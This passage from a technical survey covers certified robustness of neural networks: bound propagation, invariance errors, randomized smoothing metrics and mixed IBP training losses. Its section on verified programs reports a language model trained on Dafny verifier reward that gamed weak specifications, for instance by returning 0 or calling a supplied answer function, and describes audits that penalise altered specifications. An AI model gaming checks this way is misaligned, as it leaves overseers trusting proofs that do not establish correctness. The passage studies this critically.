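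The average has no simple formula, so they estimated its slope by sampling. Their main method, PGPE, compares the loss after adding a random disturbance to the weights with the loss after subtracting the same disturbance from the original weights. The table shows certified accuracy for a small three-layer network, measured with a complete verifier for every training method.

| Data and allowed change | IBP, ordinary | IBP, smoothed | CROWN, ordinary | CROWN, smoothed |
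|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2% | 87.0% | 90.0% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2% | 74.0% | 66.7% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 34.1% | 36.7% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 21.8% | 23.0% | 22.2% |

IBP beats CROWN in all four comparisons with ordinary training but loses all four with smoothing, as the explanation predicts. Part of the reversal comes from IBP getting worse, though. PGPE used 256 samples at a time, which explore only 128 directions among very many weights, and the training runs were short. The runs also started from networks trained on attacks, which have very loose intervals and may have put IBP at a disadvantage. CROWN's improvement with smoothing is better evidence for the explanation. It improved in three of the four cases, including by almost 8 points on MNIST at 0.3. At the larger change on each dataset, ordinary IBP training still did better than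 smoothed CROWN.

A faster smoothing method, which averages the slopes at just two perturbed settings, made it possible to train larger networks. On a five-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it raised CROWN's certified accuracy from 53.2% to 54.9%, compared with 45.4% for IBP. CROWN was well ahead even without smoothing, so the paradox is less general than the small-network results suggest. Balauca and colleagues expect tightness to matter more in deeper networks, where the errors of loose bounds multiply, and they say that jumps and sensitivity may not be the only causes of the paradox. CROWN also takes so much computation that they could not train the standard seven-layer network with it, while IBP handles that network easily.

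### A failed search or a bad minimum

Training on a bound can produce a poor network because the optimizer missed the bound's minimum or because the network at the minimum is itself poor. A developer can tell which by computing the bound for a better network trained another way. If that network also has a better bound, the optimizer missed the minimum. If its bound is worse, the bound ranks the two networks in the wrong order, and a better optimizer wouldn't fix that.

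On MNIST, training with hBox failed to find a network that hBox could certify as well as the one trained with IBP. The IBP-trained network has an IBP certificate of 86.8%, and hBox would certify at least that much on the same network because it is strictly tighter than IBP. The network trained with hBox reached only 83.7%. The same check for CROWN requires a calculation, because CROWN can be looser than IBP.

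IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is a case of the other kind. Complete verification shows that an MTL-IBP network classifies at least 63.2% of the test images correctly under any allowed change, while an attack shows that the IBP network does so for at most 57.5%. The IBP network's regret in worst-case error is therefore at least 5.7 points. Yet the IBP network has the better certificate under CROWN, which takes little compute, and the advantage of IBP-trained networks is even larger under interval bounds. The interval bound thus ranks these two networks in the wrong order, as the tighter bound did with models *a* and *b*.

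A perfect optimizer might still find a third network that beats both by combining high accuracy with tight intervals. The 2019 theorem guarantees that such a network exists if it can be large enough, but not that it would fit into seven layers of the usual width.

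## Correct certificates for the wrong property

Even a perfectly tight certificate doesn't help when the formal target counts correct answers as mistakes. A robustness certificate for a digit classifier requires the answer to stay the same under every allowed change to the image. But if the allowed changes are large enough, one of them can turn a 3 into a 5, and the classifier should then change its answer. A proof that it still answers 3 shows that it misclassifies the new image.

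### Digits that change within the certified range

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguished two kinds of error. A *sensitivity error* is the familiar adversarial example, in which a small change to a picture alters the classifier's answer but not the true label. An *invariance error* occurs when a small change alters the true label but the classifier's answer stays the same.

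Let x be a picture that the classifier f labels correctly, x* a copy in which no pixel differs by more than ε, and O(x) the label that people give to x. Then

$$\text{sensitivity error: } f(x^*)\ne f(x), \qquad \text{invariance error: } f(x^*)=f(x)\ \text{ and }\ O(x^*)\ne O(x).$$

An invariance error also requires that people can still read x* as some digit. The usual formal target includes only the first kind of error, on the assumption that no change within ε alters the true label.

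Tramèr and colleagues tested that assumption on a network that Huan Zhang and colleagues had trained with CROWN-IBP. Its certificate guaranteed 87% accuracy on the MNIST test pictures for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. Tramèr and colleagues used a program to alter 100 test digits. For each one, the program searched the training pictures of other digits for a close match, rotating, shifting, shearing and resizing them as needed. It then moved each pixel of the test digit towards the match by at most 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 random digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced a limit on the changes.

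Forty people each labelled 100 images of digits, half of them unaltered. An altered image counted as having a new label if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a digit other than the original.

| Pictures altered by up to 0.4 | People see a different digit | Network agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically | 37% | 63% |
| By hand | 88% | 12% |

(The paper's introduction gives 60% instead of 63%.) Each row adds up to 100%, as it would if the network never changed its answer. The network kept the original label on 96% of the automatically altered pictures. All of the people gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so they were not simply careless.

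Suppose the hand-altered digits are typical, so that a skilled editor could turn 88% of the test digits into different ones. A classifier that always agreed with people would have to change its answer for those digits, so no verifier could certify it on more than 12% of the test set. A perfect classifier would therefore score far lower on the formal target than the network with the 87% certificate. Because 87% and 88% add up to 175%, at least 75% of the digits would have both a certificate and a nearby picture that the network is certified to get wrong.

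Raising the limit makes this worse. Each picture has a smallest change that would make people label it differently, and once a certificate's limit exceeds that size, it requires the classifier to make a mistake. Hand editing changed the label of 26% of the digits at a limit of 0.3 and 88% at 0.4. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so a verifier could certify the pictures of at most one digit.

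Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white, so the test set contains nothing like the altered pictures. A network can therefore do well by relying on features that are even more robust than the digit's shape. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. This number is a fairly good guide to whether an MNIST digit is an 8, and remains so when pixel values change by 0.4, though it is presumably a poor guide for handwriting in general.

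### Smaller limits and better distances

One remedy would be to replace the per-pixel limit with a better measure of distance. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human judgement if every picture is closer to all pictures with the same label than to any picture with a different label. They proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

The proof first turns an aligned distance into a perfect classifier by keeping one labelled example of each digit and giving every new picture the label of its nearest example. It then turns a perfect classifier into an aligned distance by setting the distance between two pictures to 0 if they have the same label and to 1 if they don't.

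A certificate doesn't need alignment, which requires every 7 to be closer to every other 7 than to any 1, however differently people write them. It needs only a set of changes that never alter the label, and that set can leave out most harmless changes. A limit of 0.01 per pixel almost certainly meets this requirement for handwritten digits, but as the shifted 7 illustrated, it covers few of the changes that people would like the classifier to withstand.

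Tramèr and colleagues tested whether 0.4 was simply too large by training networks on attacks with limits from 0 to 0.4, then giving them altered digits that people had relabelled. Networks trained with larger limits agreed with people less often, and even limits below 0.1 gave worse results than ordinary training. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had already reported that robust networks were more vulnerable to such pictures than undefended ones.

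The reply is partly right. This test altered digits by 0.3 or 0.4, far beyond a limit of 0.1. A certificate for the smaller limit is correct about the pictures it covers, and it doesn't require the network to make any mistakes. The harm comes from training, which makes the network insensitive to changes well beyond the limit. The ordinary network also did poorly on these pictures. It matched people's labels on 33% of the relabelled digits at 0.3 and 51% at 0.4, compared with 0% and 16% for a network trained on attacks of up to 0.3. These percentages come from small samples, because most of the automatic alterations failed to change the label.

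For photographs, the usual limits are still small enough to avoid a direct conflict. Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10 and changes of 32/255 could turn a picture of one class into a picture of another. Certified training on CIFAR-10 usually targets changes of 2/255 or 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues expect the conflict to appear in other vision tasks once researchers can train networks to resist larger changes.

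Better training data help somewhat. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the training digits as well as attacking them, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large limits still did worse than an ordinary network. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both kinds of error after training on both together. That study relied on people to label the altered pictures because the earlier algorithm for generating them didn't label them correctly. Human labeling makes the remedy expensive to extend beyond small datasets.

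*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) adds the missing condition to the definition of an attack by counting a change as adversarial only if the true label stays the same. This formal target is much closer to the intended one, but it relies on a perfect labelling function that nobody can compute. Any practical version has to approximate that function, and errors in the approximation become errors in the formal target.

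### How randomized smoothing certifies a radius

Interval bounds and relaxations become slow or loose for large networks. *Randomized smoothing* scales much further because it needs only the network's predictions. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the network on the noisy image, repeats this many times, and returns the most frequent label.

Let p_A be the probability of that label, and suppose it is above one half. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the smoothed answer stays the same for every change to the picture whose length is less than

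$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

Length here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, a label that appears on 90% of the noisy copies gives a radius of 0.64, and one that appears on 99% gives 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst case for a given p_A, a network whose answer flips at a flat boundary. If noisy copies of a picture land on the correct side of that boundary with probability p_A, the original picture is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from it. A change of that length can put the picture on the boundary, where noise is equally likely to push it to either side.

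Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the radius is calculated from a lower confidence limit on p_A, estimated from N noisy copies of the picture. Even if all N copies get the same label, the limit is only α^(1/N), where α is the allowed chance of error. With the usual N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, no picture can have a certified radius above about 3.8σ.

Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, describe a second form of the radius that also uses the runner-up's probability p_B:

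$$R=\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

This radius is never smaller than the first one and can be positive even when p_A is below one half, but it requires confidence limits for several labels at once, which makes each limit looser. Delattre and colleagues also note that a gap remains between the robustness that smoothing certifies and the robustness measured with attacks in practice.

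### A score that rewards neglect of hard pictures

To compare training methods for randomized smoothing, researchers commonly average the certified radius over a test set, counting the radius as zero when the answer is wrong. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) object to this average because it can be high even for a classifier that nobody would want. They do not dispute any of the individual certificates.

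They proved that a classifier that always predicts the same class can have an arbitrarily large average radius. Noise never changes its answer, so p_A is 1 for every picture. If it predicts the most common of K classes, it is right on at least 1/K of the pictures, and its average radius is at least

$$\frac{\sigma}{K}\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/N}\big).$$

As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and this expression grows without limit, but very slowly. With ten equally common classes, σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the average radius is about 0.19, while plain training with noise reaches 0.56 on CIFAR-10. So the theorem alone doesn't show that the metric misleads anyone in practice.

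With two classes, the problem appears at realistic sample sizes. Sun and colleagues compared the one-class classifier with one that correctly classifies 90% of the noisy copies of every picture. After smoothing, the one-class classifier is right on only half the pictures, while the other is right on all of them. The table gives the average radius of each classifier for σ = 1 and α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies per picture | Always predicts one class | Right on 90% of noisy copies |
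|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The lead changes twice, and the one-class classifier stays ahead beyond 200 copies. Its advantage comes from how the formula converts p_A to a radius. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 extends a picture's radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ, which adds as much to the average as raising another picture's p_A from 0 to 0.76, while raising it from 0 to only 0.49 adds nothing.

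Most training methods don't maximize the average radius, because it depends on counting noisy copies and gives no usable gradient. They minimize surrogates, and researchers use the average radius to choose among the results. To test whether this selection had an effect, Sun and colleagues compared how strongly easy and hard CIFAR-10 pictures influence the parameters of trained networks, measured by the average size of the training gradient. They called a picture easy if the network labels more than half of its noisy copies correctly.

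With plain Gaussian training, which only adds noise to the training pictures, the ratio of easy to hard was 0.45. With CAT-RS, a 2023 method that had the highest average radius among the existing methods, it was 4.28. Three methods in between had ratios of 0.78 to 1.00, though not in the order of their average radii. Compared with plain training, all four specialized methods had more pictures with p_A near zero and more with p_A near one.

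Sun and colleagues then tried to reach a high score by deliberately favouring easy pictures. Partway through Gaussian training, they discarded every picture whose p_A was below a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5. Of the remaining pictures, they showed the network those with a larger certified radius more often. Finally, when random noise failed to cause an error, they searched for noise of the same length that did, which lets the network improve further on pictures it already gets right almost every time.

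This method set a record for average radius on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels tested, even though it used only 91%, 80% and 58% of the training images after the discarding step. The next table gives the results for σ = 0.5.

| Training method | Average radius | Certified at radius 0 | At radius 1.0 | At radius 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 38.5% | 20.6% |
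| Gaussian, favouring easy pictures | 0.760 | 59.3% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

The record-setting network is wrong, or can't be certified at all, on 9 more pictures in every hundred than the plain one. The main cause was the search for harmful noise, which cut accuracy at radius 0 from 68.5% to 59.3% while raising the average radius from 0.672 to 0.760. Discarding the hard pictures, with the other two changes in place, raised accuracy at radius 0 from 56.1% to 59.3%. A designer who selected by average radius would still include the search for harmful noise, despite the lost accuracy.

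Researchers optimized for average certified radius both when training models and when selecting methods across the field. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten used customized models and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those ten based the claim on average certified radius and did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

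Whether the result is bad depends on the use. A system that can pass uncertain pictures to a person may benefit from very large radii on the rest. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made real progress at large radii, but they give the counterexample of a face recognition system with a high average that consistently fails to learn some people's faces. They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, or the whole distribution of p_A, so that readers can see losses on hard pictures even when results on easy ones improve.

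### Programs with proofs of too little

Software verification has the same weakness, but there someone writes the property explicitly. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, programmers write *postconditions* that describe what must be true of a piece of code's output. The verifier tries to prove that they hold for every permitted input. If the postconditions omit something people care about, the proof doesn't cover it.

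In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a language model to write Dafny programs, with a reward based mainly on the verification result. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan read the outputs for five tasks and found that some of the gain came from defective specifications. One postcondition required only that the result be at least zero, so the model returned 0 and received full reward. Another specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model just called it.

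Five tasks are too few to estimate how often this happened. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each task for difficulty and for how faithful and revealing its specification was. Only 196 of the 677 tasks from the original source passed. The filter also removed easy tasks, so the share with bad specifications was lower than the 71% that failed. A new training run on filtered tasks from a wider range of sources peaked at a reward of 0.247 and ended at 0.097.

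In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method that writes Python programs by way of Dafny. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of the outputs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved properties such as termination but not that the answer was right. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification.

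The prompt probably explains much of this, because its worked example had no postcondition either. A postcondition can also be meaningful without referring to a separate specification. And most of the programs worked, with 92.6% of all attempts passing the benchmark's basic tests. On a harder set of tests, 77.4% passed, so more than a fifth of the programs that Dafny accepted failed at least one test.

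Prompts also made a large difference in *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026), which examined specifications for existing Java methods. Of 14,936 specifications that a verifier had accepted, nearly all of them written by language models, 22.7% had no postcondition and 5.6% came with altered code. The share without a postcondition was about a third under two sets of prompts but only 2.6% under another. When tested against correct and deliberately wrong outputs, only 35.6% of the specifications both accepted most of the correct outputs and rejected most of the wrong ones. This measure is approximate, since it matched the judgement of two experienced programmers on only 67 of 100 specifications.

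Houdini, an older program that contains no language model, was the best tool in that comparison when judged only by the verifier's verdict. It starts with a large set of candidate claims about a method and deletes each one that the verifier refutes. On one benchmark it obtained accepted specifications for 94.2% of the methods, compared with 68.3% for the best language model and prompt. Deleting claims reliably raises acceptance, and the score doesn't fall as the specification gets weaker.

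*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) inspected a small sample of successful outputs in three verification languages. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original task.

Requiring a postcondition rules out the emptiest proofs, but a proof can still establish the wrong property. Vempaty and colleagues built a stricter system in which every component must have a postcondition that names part of a specification. Among Rust programs that passed this check and were fully verified, 11.5% failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. Some of these failures could come from faulty translation into Rust or errors in the tests, so the rates don't directly measure how often the specifications were bad. Of 1,316 verified programs that had passed the tests on the second benchmark, only 41% also passed a separate set of checks that included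 whether the postcondition rejects wrong outputs. For the rest, the proof was not a good reason to trust the program, even though it had passed its tests.

A specification can also be detailed and wrong. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave language models C programs that contained errors and asked for specifications of what the programs should do. Some specifications let the faulty program pass. In 82% of these cases for GPT-5.5, the faulty code had misled the model, and in the rest the specification was too weak. Checks for missing or trivial postconditions would not catch a specification that repeats the program's mistake.

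If a model writes both the program and the specification, training on the verifier's verdict rewards it for writing a weaker specification. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* by fixing the specification in advance and auditing every submission. A program that verifies with its specification intact scores between 2 and 3, and a genuine partial proof scores between 0 and 1. A program that verifies only because the model altered the specification scores between −1 and 0. A submission that assumes what it should prove scores −2 or less, which is worse than submitting nothing.

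The audit would not have caught the program that returned 0 in Tan's experiment, because the specification was weak to begin with and the model had not changed it. When people had written the specifications carefully, training on them helped with more than the proofs. After this training, Ma and colleagues' models could write and verify 93.5% of held-out programs from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny code, up from 66.1%. The models' patches also resolved 72.5% of issues in real Python projects, up from 59.6%, as graded by the projects' own tests, which the models had not seen.

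## Training on one objective and certifying with another

A guarantee has to come from a sound bound, but the training loss doesn't have to be one. A designer can train a model on whatever loss works best and compute a certificate afterwards. A loose bound then makes the certificate weaker without affecting the model. This works almost perfectly for average error but only partly for worst-case error, because verifiers can prove very little about a network that wasn't trained to be easy to verify.

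### A held-out test for average error

Suppose a classifier makes 500 mistakes on 10,000 examples that played no part in its training. If its true error is p, the number of mistakes follows the same distribution as the number of heads in 10,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, uses as the certificate the largest p that would give 500 or fewer mistakes with a probability of at least δ:

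$$\max\Big\{p:\ \sum_{j=0}^{500}\binom{10000}{j}p^j(1-p)^{10000-j}\ \ge\ \delta\Big\}.$$

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the certificate is 5.4%. Hoeffding's inequality gives 6.2% for the same test. The difference is larger for very accurate classifiers. With no mistakes in 10,000 examples, the exact calculation gives 0.03% and Hoeffding's inequality gives 1.2%. Langford calls the exact bound "essentially, perfectly tight" because it fails about as often as the chosen confidence allows, unless the true error is very small.

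The formula for the bound doesn't depend on the network's size or training method. The designer can minimize cross-entropy, stop whenever the results look good and still get a certificate within half a percentage point of the measured error. Training never uses the bound, so it can't favour models that are easy to bound.

The certificate requires the test examples to be drawn independently from the same source as future examples. Langford calls this the only assumption in his model that nobody can verify. In one of his examples, a classifier predicts rain from each day's weather readings, but consecutive days are not quite independent.

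The designer must also choose the classifier without knowing the test examples. If the designer instead tests 300 classifiers and keeps the best one, which makes 500 mistakes, dividing the 5% chance of failure among all 300 classifiers raises the certificate to 5.8%. The increase is small, but calculating it requires knowing how many classifiers were tested, and nobody knows that number for a public test set that research groups have used for years.

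### Why training on attacks isn't enough

A held-out test requires knowing whether the classifier failed on each example. For ordinary error, the designer compares the classifier's answer with the label. For worst-case error, the classifier fails on a picture if any allowed change to it causes a mistake. An attack can prove failure by finding such a change, but only a verifier can prove that none exists.

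Training on attacks produces networks that resist many of them. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one such network in *CTBENCH* classified 88.7% of the unaltered test pictures correctly and 72.4% under a strong attack. A verifier with 1,000 seconds per picture certified none of the first ten pictures for this network or for any of the other nine attack-trained networks in the benchmark. Ten pictures are a small sample, and by Langford's bound, up to 26% of the pictures could still be certifiable. Trying all 10,000 at that rate could take almost four months.

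The difficulty comes largely from ReLUs that the verifier can't prove to be always on or always off, since a complete verifier may have to consider both cases for each one. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, used interval bounds to count such units on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and found that they made up 65.5% of the units in an attack-trained network but only 1.2% in a network trained with interval bound propagation (IBP). The first figure partly reflects how loose intervals are for attack-trained networks. *CTBENCH* instead counted the units that actually switched when random noise altered MNIST digits, and found about a third as many after IBP training as after an advanced form of attack training.

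A model therefore has to be trained to be certifiable, much as Zhu and colleagues had to compress their freely trained language models to get a useful certificate. The practical question is how much of the verified loss training has to include.

### Three ways to mix an attack with a bound

For each picture, let L_adv be the loss at the point an attack finds, L* the true worst-case loss and L_ver the verified loss from interval bounds. Then

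$$L_{\text{adv}}\le L^*\le L_{\text{ver}}.$$

Training can use either end of this range or something in between. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of losses as *expressive* if it stays within the range and moves continuously from L_adv to L_ver, never decreasing, as a parameter α goes from 0 to 1.

SABR, the method that Müller and colleagues introduced, propagates intervals through the network for only a small part of the allowed region. It starts with an attack, which finds a harmful point x_adv. It then chooses a smaller radius τ = λε, where λ is between 0 and 1, and moves the point just far enough towards the original picture for a box of radius τ around it to fit inside the allowed region. If a pixel has a value of 0.5, ε is 0.1 and λ is 0.1, the attack might raise the pixel to 0.6. SABR moves it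 back to 0.59 and propagates the interval from 0.58 to 0.60. Calling the adjusted point x′, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SABR}}=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne y}e^{u_i(x',\tau)}\Big),$$

where u_i(x′, τ) is the interval limit on the lead of wrong label i over the small box. Setting λ to 1 gives plain IBP, and letting it shrink to 0 gives attack training.

Suppose the earlier function relu(x + 1) − relu(x), with x between −1 and 1, is a wrong label's lead over the correct one. Its true maximum is 1, but plain IBP gives an upper bound of 2. With λ = 0.1, an attack that finds x = 1 produces a box from 0.8 to 1. The upper bound on that box is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, which is much closer to the true maximum and still above it. But if a weak attack stops at x = −0.5, the box runs from −0.6 to −0.4 and the upper bound is only 0.6, which is below the true maximum.

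MTL-IBP, from De Palma and colleagues, averages the attack loss and the verified loss:

$$L_{\text{MTL}}=(1-\alpha)L_{\text{adv}}+\alpha L_{\text{ver}}.$$

De Palma and colleagues found the best balance of clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with α between 0.001 and 0.01 for image perturbations of up to 2/255, and around 0.5 for perturbations of up to 8/255. Even a 1% weight on the verified loss can matter, because interval bounds grow exponentially with depth unless training restrains them, and this makes the verified loss very large.

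AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues published in June 2026, replaces the attack loss with guidance from a teacher. The teacher is a network of the same design that someone has already trained on attacks, and its parameters stay fixed. It receives the unaltered picture x, while the student receives a version altered by an attack on the student. The loss is

$$L_{\text{AD-CERT}}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_t(x)\,\|\,P_s(x_{\text{adv}})\big)+\alpha L_{\text{ver}},$$

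where P_t and P_s are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the labels. The student learns to answer under attack as the teacher answers without one.

The teacher also gives the student a finite target. Cross-entropy with the correct label always falls further as that label's lead grows. If the teacher instead gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 and a wrong label 0.05, the divergence is lowest when the student's lead over that wrong label is ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the training loss smoother.

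These losses are sound only at λ = 1 or α = 1, where they reduce to the verified loss. Suppose a picture has an attack loss of 0.8, a worst-case loss of 0.9 and a verified loss of 5. With α = 0.01, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.84, which is below the worst-case loss and so isn't an upper bound on it. AD-CERT departs further from the original scheme because its teacher term is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Balauca and colleagues describe the leading methods as adding artificial unsoundness to interval bounds so that the bounds restrict the network less. The certificates remain valid because a sound verifier computes them after training, without using the training loss.

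### The gain over plain IBP

The table gives results for the standard seven-layer network on CIFAR-10. The AD-CERT figures come from Melis and colleagues, and the others come from *CTBENCH*. "Attacked" is the share of images still classified correctly under attack.

| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Attacked, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
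| Attacks only | 88.7% | about 0 | 72.4% | 78.7% | about 0 | 35.9% |
| IBP | 67.5% | 56.0% | 56.1% | 48.5% | 35.3% | 35.5% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 63.6% | 65.6% | 52.7% | 35.3% | 36.1% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% | 54.3% | 35.4% | 36.0% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 68.4% | 53.7% | 35.8% | 36.7% |

At 2/255, the mixed losses beat IBP by 10 to 12 points in clean accuracy and 8 to 9 points in certified accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, AD-CERT raised clean accuracy from 26.8% to 40.1% and certified accuracy from 19.8% to 28.2%. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by 4 to 6 points, but certified accuracy hardly changed.

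The differences among the mixed losses are much smaller. When Melis and colleagues trained three networks with each method at 8/255, certified accuracy averaged 35.8% for AD-CERT and 35.1% for MTL-IBP, and MTL-IBP's results varied by about 0.9 points from run to run. De Palma and colleagues also tried mixing the attack and the bound inside the cross-entropy formula (CC-IBP) and mixing the logarithms of the two losses (Exp-IBP). With careful tuning, all of these methods and SABR gave similar results, which supports their view that being able to adjust the balance matters more than the formula.

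De Palma and colleagues tested whether mixed losses bring gains because they estimate the worst-case loss more accurately than interval bounds do. They evaluated CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR on pictures not used in training, and approximated the true worst-case loss with a much tighter upper bound, computed on 100 pictures by running a complete verifier for 15 seconds on each wrong label. The most accurate training loss did not always produce the best network. At 2/255, the best networks came from losses that were above the tighter bound on average. These losses therefore overestimated the true worst-case loss on average, though nothing guaranteed this for any particular picture. At 8/255, the best networks came from losses that were below the tighter bound on average.

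A better explanation is that a mixed loss conflicts less with accuracy. Müller and colleagues compared the direction in which each training loss moves the parameters with the direction that most reduces ordinary cross-entropy. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions are the same, was 0.56 for IBP and 0.81 for SABR. *CTBENCH* found that at small radii, the networks with the most certified images had the loosest intervals. At large radii this pattern was much weaker, and carelessly reducing the restriction on the weights could lower certified accuracy.

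### Measuring worst-case accuracy from both sides

Once a network is no longer trained for tight intervals, interval bounds are a poor measure of its robustness. When Müller and colleagues shrank the SABR box, the number of images that interval bounds could certify fell quickly. The number that a complete verifier could certify rose at first and fell only when the box became very small. Someone who checked these networks only with interval bounds would have mistaken the initial improvement for a decline.

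Researchers therefore use an attack to find an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy and a verifier to find a lower bound. Melis and colleagues first check that the network classifies the unaltered picture correctly, then attack it. If the attack fails, they try to certify the picture with plain intervals, then tighter relaxations, and finally a complete verifier, moving on only when a method fails and stopping after 1,000 seconds. For AD-CERT at 2/255, out of every 100 pictures, the network misclassifies about 21 without an attack, the attack fools it on about another 11, the verifiers certify about 65, and about 3 remain undecided. The worst-case accuracy on the test set is therefore between 65.1% and 68.4%.

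The IBP network's worst-case accuracy is between 56.0% and 56.1%. Its certificate is almost perfectly tight, but its worst-case accuracy is at least 9 points below AD-CERT's. Narrowing the AD-CERT range to 3 points took about 73 hours of certification, compared with about 7 hours of training on the same kind of hardware.

This bracket covers only the test pictures. A designer can extend the result to new pictures by applying the held-out bound to the number of certified test pictures. With 6,508 of 10,000 certified, at least 64.3% of new pictures would be certifiable, at 95% confidence. This calculation isn't valid if anyone chose the training settings using results on those same pictures, as researchers in this field commonly do.

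Comparing methods by a single pair of accuracies can also mislead, because every mixed loss has a setting that trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues recommend reporting the *Pareto front* instead, the set of results that no other setting beats on both measures. On their fronts for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and Tiny ImageNet, SABR generally has the highest clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy. The *CTBENCH* figures in the table favour certified accuracy, and from those alone SABR appears worse on both measures.

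At 8/255, all four methods that Kaulen and colleagues compared contribute to the combined front, including plain IBP, so the benefit of mixing is much less certain than at 2/255.

### What remains lost

The mixed losses still reduce accuracy a lot. On CIFAR-10, *CTBENCH* reports a clean accuracy of 91.3% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Training on attacks at 2/255 lowers this by less than 3 points, while AD-CERT's student is 9.5 points below its attack-trained teacher. The verified loss appears to cause nearly all of this drop. When Melis and colleagues left it out and trained a student only to follow the teacher, the student's accuracy was 88.6% on clean images and 73.6% under attack, slightly better than its teacher. Adding the verified loss with a weight of 1% lowered these figures to 79.2% and 68.4%.

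At 8/255, AD-CERT's student is almost 20 points below its teacher in clean accuracy and 5 points below it under attack. On MNIST the student is within 1 point of its teacher on both measures, so the loss of accuracy depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the kind of network. SortNet, which uses units that limit how much its output can change, reaches 40.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, higher than any ReLU network in the table. At 2/255, it reaches 56.9%, well below the networks trained with any of the three mixed losses.

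A student can keep more clean accuracy by copying its teacher's internal features instead of its output probabilities. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) combined feature copying with the CC-IBP loss, again using attack-trained teachers of the same design as the students. The resulting method, CC-Dist, had 81.6% clean and 64.6% certified accuracy at 2/255, compared with 79.2% and 65.1% for AD-CERT. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with AD-CERT's settings, its certified accuracy was only 59.8%. They acknowledge that more tuning might have reduced the difference, so the original figure is the fairer comparison.

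Training on an unsound loss also deprives the designer of a useful signal. If the verified loss on a picture falls below ln 2, every wrong label's limit is negative, so the picture is certified. A low mixed loss does not guarantee certification. Melis and colleagues note that this makes it impractical to choose among versions of a network by their robust loss, so they average the parameters from different points in training instead.

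### Does selection by certificate bring the bound back?

Designers still have to choose λ or α, and they usually do so by comparing certificates. This arguably makes the bound an objective again, optimized by the designer instead of the training algorithm. It does little harm with a held-out test, because certificates from tests of the same size rank classifiers in the same order as their measured errors. The objection is stronger for verification, because verification gaps vary from network to network and can change the ranking.

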